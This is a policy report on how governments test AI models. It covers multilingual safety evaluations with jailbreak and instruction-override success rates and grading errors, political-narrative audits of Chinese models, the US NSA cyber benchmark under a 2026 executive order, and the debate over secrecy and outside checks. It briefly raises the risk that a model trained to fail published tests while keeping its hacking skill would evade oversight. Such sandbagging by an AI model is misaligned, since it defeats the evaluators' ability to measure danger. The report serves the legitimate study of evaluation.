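The fullest public evidence on weak safeguards and misread answers comes from a joint exercise by NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, in the months before February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain, but not the United States, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages.

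The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts by hand or by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. A third model and people at the institutes then graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Where their grades differed, the published safety rates use the human ones.

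On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English. Protections were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak attempts.

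| Language | People and grading model disagreed | What the institutes noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 18.9% | Attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Some answers switched into English or made no sense |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Some answers gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions |
| Farsi | 8.9% | The grading model missed refusals that did not come at the start |
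| French | 8.3% | Safety was within about one percentage point of English on average |
| Korean | 6.7% | Answers about Korea itself were sometimes vague |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less | One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English |

These disagreement rates overstate how well the grading model performed, because most answers were acceptable and easy to mark. Japan's institute published the full counts for 400 questions put to each model. For the first model, people found 81 unacceptable answers, and the grading model caught only 41 of them. For the second, it caught 11 of 30. It never marked an answer unacceptable that people had accepted. If the institute had relied on the grading model alone, it would have reported that about 10 per cent of the first model's answers were unacceptable, rather than the 20 per cent that people found.

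The grading model most often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The tested model explained what the sample would need and advised consulting a professional. The grading model accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it.

Small details mattered in Farsi too. In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, usually because the Farsi answer was mostly safe but contained one unsafe suggestion. When a user asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, the model's English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and telling the authorities, while its Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour directly. The grading model missed these details.

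Some answers passed only because the model failed at the task. One French prompt told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the moon landing. The model produced a different question, about the world's largest country, and its answer counted as acceptable. A more capable model might fail the test because decoding the question correctly would break the instruction to avoid space travel.

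The human grades also have weaknesses. Most languages had few reviewers, and Farsi had only one. According to the Japanese team, the graders could see the grading model's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. Local law also caused confusion. A prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, but the Cantonese grader worked in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016.

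Fluent speakers clearly improve grading. The exercise provides much less evidence about regional knowledge of threats, because its questions were general ones about crime and privacy, and the models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are now far behind the best.

### Agents in nine languages

*S-Eval* (2024) found that models were less safe in languages with less available text, although three closed models were fairly consistent across languages. The network found no such pattern in its later exercise on agents.

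*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents handled 156 tasks, involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. One agent behaved safely in about 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 per cent. The overall rate of safe behaviour was slightly higher in English, but only because of one agent. With 156 tasks, a rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

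Grading was harder than in the earlier exercise. The two grading models disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. Drawing on the earlier exercise, the organisers kept the models' grades off the human graders' main worksheet, which may explain some of the extra disagreement. An agent's long chain of actions is also harder to judge than a single answer.

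Translation can break an agent test. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the software tool that looks up customers, the tool fails, and the testers can't learn whether the agent would have leaked the customer's details. Seah and colleagues found several such mismatches and could not check every translated tool.

### Chinese state narratives in two languages

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested whether they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. The White House had asked for such tests in its AI Action Plan that July, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*.

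NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The models' answers were censored in both English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) states that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

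V3.1 was about twice as likely as its American rivals to repeat the party's line in English, and four to six times as likely in Chinese. Even in Chinese, it did so in only about 12 per cent of answers, so the ratio alone can make the behaviour sound more common than it was.

The language of the question mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In an expanded version of the test, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testers who worked only in English would have missed most of the problem. The academic paper *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports a similar split in moral judgements about institutions. DeepSeek's judgements differed from those of Western models in Mandarin, but hardly at all in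 English.

Deciding which statements were misleading takes knowledge of China. NIST credits universities and other federal agencies with helping to build some of the evaluation's private benchmarks, but it doesn't identify in its announcement who wrote the political questions. Who wrote them matters because the answer key can be a political choice. For example, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) fails models that describe Taiwan as part of China, an answer that would earn full marks on a test written in Beijing. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English.

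A critical blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives. That may explain the result, but it doesn't help a student who asks about Tiananmen Square and gets the Chinese Communist Party's answer. A fairer complaint is that CAISI looked only for Chinese government narratives, on the orders of the rival US government. The Commerce Secretary then presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

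Other researchers have made the missing comparison. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs each sensitive question about China with a similar one about another country. It pairs Tiananmen, for example, with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. For 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its counterpart. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares DeepSeek R1 with other models on 100 questions about China and 100 about American politics, and found that R1 stood out only on the questions about China. These results support CAISI's basic finding, although most of the comparison models in the second study were Western, and a different set could have changed the result.

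The same study found that R1 behaved differently when Amazon's cloud service hosted it, and no longer stood out on China. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so its results may not match what users of another service see.

CAISI seems to have given this subject less attention since then. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covered five areas of ability, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered abilities, security and safeguards. Neither reported a test of political narratives.

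These tests also measure only how a model answers political questions. A model that never repeats propaganda unprompted might still write 500 fake posts on request, which is closer to what an influence operation needs.

### What officials know and what companies can see

Police who arrest a recruiter may find his messages on his phone and hear from the people he approached. Intelligence services may know who pays for a network of fake accounts. Diplomats follow local politics closely enough to know which rumours would start a riot and which people would laugh off. A company can't get most of this information from local newspapers.

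Developers can see how people use their products. A company might notice that 30 new accounts have all asked for harvest invitations in January, in the same odd phrasing, but its staff would think a farm was hiring workers. The police might have the Brotherhood's phrases from a seized phone but no idea that anyone was using a chatbot to write them. Either side could miss the operation alone, but together they would probably spot it. Sharing information in this way doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't see how they are used.

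The police could give the company a list of warning signs without revealing where they came from, as the NNSA did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Unlike the physics of a bomb, however, a group's slang can change quickly, and within months the list might flag only innocent users such as farmers. A single test before release would therefore not be enough, and regional specialists would need to stay in touch with developers.

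Regional expertise is probably more valuable for influence operations than for recruitment. A recruiter usually speaks his recruits' language already, but someone running an influence operation is often a foreigner pretending to be a local, and he may need help writing fluently and naturally. Testers could measure this uplift harmlessly by asking people in the region to read real local posts alongside a model's posts on an uncontroversial subject, such as football, and guess which ones the model wrote.

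Very little has been published about diplomats, police or intelligence analysts taking part in language and regional testing. The published accounts of the two network exercises and CAISI's announcements on DeepSeek and Kimi do not mention any of them writing a threat model or grading an answer, though CAISI's unnamed federal partners may have included some of these specialists. The closest published example is Amazon's study of attack plans, which used some graders with police or intelligence experience, but that was private work on weapons. The case for using serving officials is therefore as untested in language and regional work as it is for chemical and biological weapons.

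### Translators, universities and local groups

Much of the work doesn't need a government. Commercial translators can fix clumsy wording and catch answers that a grading model has misread. But a translator normally has to reproduce the original question, including its faults. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation isn't enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. A company could pay good translators to rewrite the questions, which would be cheap and solve a large part of the problem.

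Universities employ researchers who have studied one region for decades, and some of them have interviewed former fighters. These researchers can also publish their methods and disagree with ministers. Australia already takes this approach to some extent. It drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, for the ten-language exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Academics rarely see fresh intelligence, but they may be able to tell testers when prompts don't match how people in the region talk.

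Civil-society groups can reach more people. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a challenge that Singapore ran in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. Local groups may also hear a new code word before the police do. But testing for terrorism is riskier for volunteers than testing for stereotypes, because an armed group might take revenge on them, or neighbours might suspect them of informing and stop trusting them.

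Emigrants are another source of expertise. Canada's institute graded both the Farsi and the Cantonese answers, so testing a model in Farsi did not require help from Iran. But emigrants' slang can go out of date, and some emigrants have strong views about the government they left.

Using outsiders also reduces the risk that officials will treat lawful dissent as a threat. Even democratic governments have done this, as when the FBI spied on Martin Luther King in the 1960s. If a government supplies the list of suspicious phrases, it may end up deciding which political slogans a chatbot will help millions of users write, and those users never see the list. In an extreme case from the Taiwan benchmark, a Chinese service returned an error message when asked whether Taiwan is a country.

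This is a good reason to limit what officials do, but not to exclude them. Testers could ask them to identify only conduct, such as arranging violence or hiding who is behind a campaign, and not to judge opinions. Testers could then add peaceful examples to every set of questions, such as an invitation to a protest, an angry sermon, and an editorial from an exiles' newspaper. Scholars and local groups could check whether the rubric flags these examples. The phrases themselves might have to stay secret, but the testers could still publish how often the rubric wrongly flagged peaceful examples as terrorism.

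## How do governments get access to models, and who can check their verdicts?

A government can download an open-weight model like anyone else. To test a closed model before release, it needs the developer to hand the model over, which no US federal law requires. American officials get access by agreement, and companies may ignore the officials' findings. Since June 2026, outsiders have had few ways to check whether those findings are right.

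### Access by agreement

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements, which gave CAISI access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover any other developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that built on earlier partnerships, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that five companies were then giving CAISI early access. Meta was not one of them. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta to join.

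CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, often on reduced-safeguard models, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Both sides can benefit when companies give CAISI access to their models. Microsoft regularly tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gold that CAISI had much less staff and computing power than the companies, and that the partnerships could ease the shortage.

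Testers can run most tests by sending the model requests and reading its replies. For some, they need its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that they can run it on their own computers. Whoever holds the weights has to guard them against foreign spies, and CAISI could not hold them safely without a secure computing centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a much larger CAISI, recommends a heavily protected centre with no outside connections. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 leading chips would be enough, compared with 200,000 in one of xAI's data centres.

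### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced the new agreements. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a separate process for getting access to the companies' models. This process covers only cyber abilities, and the NSA has the main role rather than CAISI.

The White House order required officials to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and so become "covered frontier models", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order lists nobody from the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, among those consulted on this decision, and it doesn't mention CAISI. Commerce had only a consulting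 role in designing the scheme, through the head of NIST.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. The company can then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The partners get early access so they can better secure critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

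The 30 days come before a model goes to trusted partners, so officials may have more than a month before its general release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find the risks, that major developers may decline to take part, and that officials may define covered models too narrowly. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

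Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This does not rule out such requirements altogether, because officials can still use powers they have under other laws.

The White House finished the framework almost on time. On 3 August, an official said it was final but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests the next day. It doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*, and still had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

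Some details have come out anyway. Semafor cites a Politico report that the scheme covers only the most capable American models. The White House also told developers in August that it would leave out open-weight models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). This is an odd choice, because testing before release is especially valuable for a model that developers can't take back once people have downloaded it. The exclusion makes more sense if open-weight models stay far behind closed ones, but UK AISI put the gap in cyber skills at only four to seven months.

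Little is known about how the framework has worked since. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". He did not say whether the voluntary framework was fully running, or whether any company had shared an unreleased model with the NSA.

### One model's path to release

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and plans to release it to several banks and power companies on 1 May and to the public in June.

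In March, the company asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. The NSA runs its benchmark, and the director decides that Heron passes the threshold. The company learns Heron's score only if officials think it appropriate to share the assessment. On 1 April, the company gives officials access. Under a separate agreement, it also gives CAISI a version of Heron without safeguards, and CAISI finds that this version can break into a copy of a hospital's network. CAISI's staff send the company a written account of the attack.

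The company's engineers might strengthen the safeguards within a day, as OpenAI did when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They might also disagree with CAISI, or decide that the repair can wait until after launch. Neither CAISI nor the NSA's director can make them delay the launch, and the director decides only whether Heron counts as covered. The company could also have refused to share Heron, or never asked about it.

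As Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A company may therefore release a model that did badly in CAISI's tests, and a department with the right legal powers may block one that did well.

Companies still have good reasons to listen. If criminals used Heron to attack a hospital, the company would not want a court to see that it had ignored a written warning.

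### Did test results decide the fate of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which then went offline. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Both companies needed the government's consent even though the United States had no licensing system for AI models.

Transformer reports that CAISI, the government's main tester, was only peripherally involved in these decisions, which suggests that test results didn't drive them. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, the former AI czar.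 Politico named seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of them from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

This is fairly good evidence that CAISI's results did not settle the matter, but much weaker evidence that the models' abilities played no part. The Congressional Research Service describes the model that Anthropic had to suspend as showing advanced cyber capabilities, and officials could have learned of these from Anthropic's own documents or from UK AISI. The NSA may also have run undisclosed tests. Transformer was arguing for a stronger CAISI, so it had some reason to stress how little attention CAISI received.

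One way to find out would be to check whether models with similar test results were treated similarly, but outsiders can't do this because CAISI stopped publishing its assessments that same month. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic since February, so it is hard to rule out that dislike of the company influenced the decision.

### CAISI's troubles

CAISI's position weakened during 2026. In April, the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement, Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

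In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article also reports that the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued to test models internally.

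The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. They finished the framework in August, but in November ABC News reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August. CAISI may have published some work during the halt, since its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI dates from that summer.

The White House has also taken more direct control of CAISI's managers. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run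 CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that CAISI might gain influence and money from being closer to the president, and a White House official told The Information that the move would solve problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The dispute over Mythos suggests that officials can easily overlook a tester that is far from the president, though one close to him is easier to pressure.

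Now that CAISI has stopped publishing its results, outsiders are less likely to notice such pressure, which makes reporting informally to the White House much more worrying.

In the autumn, CAISI also received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate government work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from CAISI or NIST.

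### How Britain and the European Union differ

UK AISI can't force a company to hand over a model either. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 before release, the institute could do little about it. In other ways, it is much better placed than CAISI.

Sources disagree about how much richer it is. Transformer gives it almost six times CAISI's funding, ABC News about eight times, and the Federation of American Scientists roughly ten. Most of the disagreement is about CAISI's budget:

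| Source | What it counts for CAISI | UK AISI's $88 million for 2026, divided by that figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | $15 million: a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan | 5.9 |
| ABC News | $10 million: the yearly allocation only | 8.8 |

The estimate of eight times is probably based on a slightly lower British figure. The estimate of ten times dates from 2025, and the proposal containing it lists £100 million of initial funding for UK AISI, which isn't a yearly budget. For 2026, "six to nine times" is a fair summary. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, but it may still have almost three times as much money per person to spend on pay and computing.

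The British institute also has close ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. According to Transformer, these ties give the institute more influence than CAISI has. Such influence depends on people, though, and a new prime minister could choose a different adviser.

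Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to check that it complies with the law or to investigate a serious risk, and can demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in court.

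The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The European Commission has no spy agency or weapons laboratory, so it must ask national governments for secret knowledge, and they may refuse. France, for example, is unlikely to share its warhead designs to help the Commission's AI Office write better test questions.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
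| Main civilian tester | CAISI | UK AISI | The Commission's AI Office |
| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it block a model? | No, but other officials have done so | No | The Commission can order a recall |
| Where would secret knowledge come from? | The NSA, the NNSA and other agencies | The security agencies | Member states, if they choose to share it |

### The argument over secrecy

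If the NSA published its benchmark, hackers could see which attacks American officials know how to detect, and choose others. Merve Hickok, who leads an AI policy research group, acknowledges this reason for secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), although she opposes much of the order.

If a test is published, a developer that wants to avoid official attention could also train its model to fail the exercises while keeping the rest of its hacking ability. The test would then no longer measure how dangerous the model is.

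Semafor adds that early access gives the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. Semafor also argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

One argument against secrecy is that officials can make mistakes. Suppose the NSA judges 12 models a year and gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that it gets all 12 right is 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent, so in most years at least one verdict would be wrong. Without any outside check, the NSA might never learn its true accuracy.

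The people affected by a mistaken verdict can do little about it. Hickok notes that a developer whose staff lack clearances may not learn the result, and that secret decisions are hard to contest. The order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. But officials who approve medicines or set car safety standards publish at least some of their criteria, and courts or independent experts can eventually review their records.

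Keeping a verdict secret also stops other people from learning from it. Because CAISI published its results on DeepSeek's political answers, researchers could compare them with their own and ask better questions. Hickok warns that foreign governments and businesses may also hesitate to trust American models on the basis of a secret assessment by an American spy agency.

Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different parts of the test:

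| Part of the test | What secrecy protects | What outsiders could check if it were public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exercises | Knowledge of software flaws, and the test's usefulness | Whether the exercises resemble real attacks |
| The threshold | The ability to catch models built to score just below it | Whether the threshold is reasonable |
| Time, access and computing power used | Very little | Whether testers had a fair chance of finding problems |
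| The verdict on each model | Some commercial information | Whether similar models receive similar treatment |
| Estimated error rates and number of models tested | Almost nothing | Whether the test works |

The exercises should stay secret, and there is a decent case for hiding the exact threshold, but the argument for hiding the rest is weak. Criminals might use a verdict to choose a model, but companies already advertise how capable their models are. UK AISI publishes how often each model finishes its cyber ranges, how much computing power it allowed and what went wrong, without publishing everything an attacker would want. Publishing is easier for UK AISI than for the NSA because UK AISI doesn't say that these tests rely on secret information. Even so, the NSA could publish its error rates without revealing the exercises.

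### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA protects government computers and breaks into foreign ones. General Joshua Rudd, who decides which models are covered, leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. In spring 2026, he set up a joint task force to put frontier models on the two organisations' most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A former deputy commander said AI tools were becoming essential for attack and defence.

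The two jobs conflict when someone finds a software flaw, because telling the software's maker so it can repair the flaw makes the flaw less useful for attacks. In 2017, hackers published a tool, widely attributed to the NSA, that exploited a Windows flaw the agency had reportedly known about for years. Microsoft had already released a repair, but many organisations had not installed it, and the WannaCry attack, which used the flaw, disrupted hospitals across England.

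A model that is good at finding flaws will find some during a test. The order also created a clearinghouse, which the NSA helps run, to find flaws and get them repaired. But the order doesn't require officials to send the clearinghouse every flaw that turns up during a benchmark test. It allows for limits on how the government may use a model it receives for testing, but the framework that should contain those limits is secret, so the public can't tell whether the NSA may also use the model in its own operations.

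The NSA is also a customer. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported in June that some NSA staff had lost access to a model they were using. An agency that wants to buy a product may be reluctant to criticise it in public. It may also be tempted to set the threshold low to get an early look at more models.

None of this shows that the NSA has misused the scheme. The people who carry out its attacks are also among those best able to recognise a dangerous one, so excluding them would lose much of the expertise that makes government testing worthwhile. It would be more sensible to have someone outside the NSA judge its test as well.

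### Ways to check the verdicts

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It suggests placing an outside assessor between the developers and the deciding agencies. The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centres for this role, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

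A second assessor would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the NSA's. Suppose it also got 90 per cent of verdicts right in the example above. The two would disagree about 18 per cent of models (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), or roughly two a year, and officials could look at those again. Both would be wrong about only 1 per cent of models, or about one every eight years.

Real assessors would share more mistakes than this, especially if they used the same benchmark. The proposed research centres also work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department. The Federation of American Scientists counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would save time, but a centre might hesitate to contradict an agency that gives it work. A centre sponsored by the Energy Department would be a better choice if it had the right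 skills.

Under the same proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This is an easy improvement, because a company can learn why it does or doesn't qualify without learning anything about the benchmark. At present, officials and developers could favour one bank over its competitors, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they had a good reason.

Congress could do more of the checking itself. The Federation of American Scientists proposal for a larger CAISI includes annual reports to Congress, a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years and a study of its scientific quality by the National Academies. The same measures would suit the NSA's scheme. Auditors with clearances could read the classified results and publish an unclassified summary, including how many models the NSA tested, how often it changed a verdict and how many flaws it reported for repair.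 They would not need hacking expertise to see whether the NSA had reported any flaws.

Giving CAISI a basis in law would protect it from a hostile administration, because the White House could no longer abolish it simply by reorganising a department. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would provide that basis and raise CAISI's yearly funding to $20 million. But Transformer describes the bill as mainly letting CAISI continue its current work with more stability, so CAISI's findings would still not be binding. A larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license private auditors, but as drafted it would not force companies to follow the auditors' advice.

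Newer bills would give test results legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest, by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that by December the "voluntary" arrangements were hardly voluntary.

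Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants binding tests. On 30 November, he proposed that government agencies or licensed private testers carry them out, and that the government be able to block a model's training or use under certain conditions, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which neither the agreements nor the order requires anyone to test. Large developers can afford to comply more easily than their smaller competitors, but Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

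Secrecy would be harder to justify if verdicts were binding, because a company can ignore an unfair opinion that has no legal force, but an unfair order could cost it billions of dollars. Any law that lets officials block a model should therefore include a right of appeal. A small panel of judges or scientists with security clearances could hear appeals without publishing the exercises. The panel should not be part of the NSA.

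Private audits are moving faster than legislation. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included hiring external auditors. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. The auditors will check a company's internal controls and report to a committee of its own board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They may catch problems a company has missed, but the accord gives them no power over the NSA's verdicts. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, says more powerful models are harder to oversee, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

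New York State tried another approach in November, when it launched a testing programme with more than 80 scientists and a university research centre. They can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so they can't check a federal verdict before a model's release. But they could test the model afterwards and publish what they find. If it easily broke into their practice networks after the federal government had let it through, the public would have reason to question that verdict.

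The elections of November 2026 improved the chances of a federal law. Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has resisted most limits on the industry, so a strong bill would need considerable Republican support. He could let CAISI resume publishing its assessments without a new law.

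## Should countries pool their testing?

A new chatbot from California can reach users in Tokyo and Nairobi on the day it launches. Few governments besides those of the US and UK are known to test such models before release, and those two often test the same model. Governments could pool the work, for example by sharing results or running tests together. There are four arguments for this, and they support different kinds of pooling.

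### What other countries know, and what they need

No country has all the necessary expertise. Japanese police investigated Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-gas attacks in the 1990s, and Kenyan police know how al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, recruits Kiswahili speakers. American officials could learn from both. Pooling helps most with languages, regional threats and intelligence about particular groups, because that knowledge is local. It helps least with nuclear weapons design, since the United States has built dozens of types of warhead and would learn little physics from most of its allies.

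Countries without a leading AI developer have their own reason to want pooled testing, because criminals can use American or Chinese models against them, but their governments have no domestic company to ask for early access. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. These governments can test a model once it is on sale, but that is too late to affect the launch, and they are unlikely to get a version without safeguards. The developer's home country also has some reason to share its findings, since an attack on a Canadian bank could harm the bank's American customers.

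### Three teams looking for one flaw

Independent teams can catch more than one team alone. Suppose a model has a flaw, and any one team finds it with probability 0.4. Three independent teams all miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

Of 100 such flaws, one team would find about 40, a second would find about 24 more, and a third about 14 more, for a total of about 78.

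If all three teams try the same attacks, however, they will find the same 40 flaws, and three countries will have paid for one result. Real teams fall between these two cases. The middle column below assumes a 50 per cent chance that the teams use the same method on a given flaw, and so all find it or all miss it.

| Number of teams | Always independent | Same method half the time | Always the same method |
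| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 40% |

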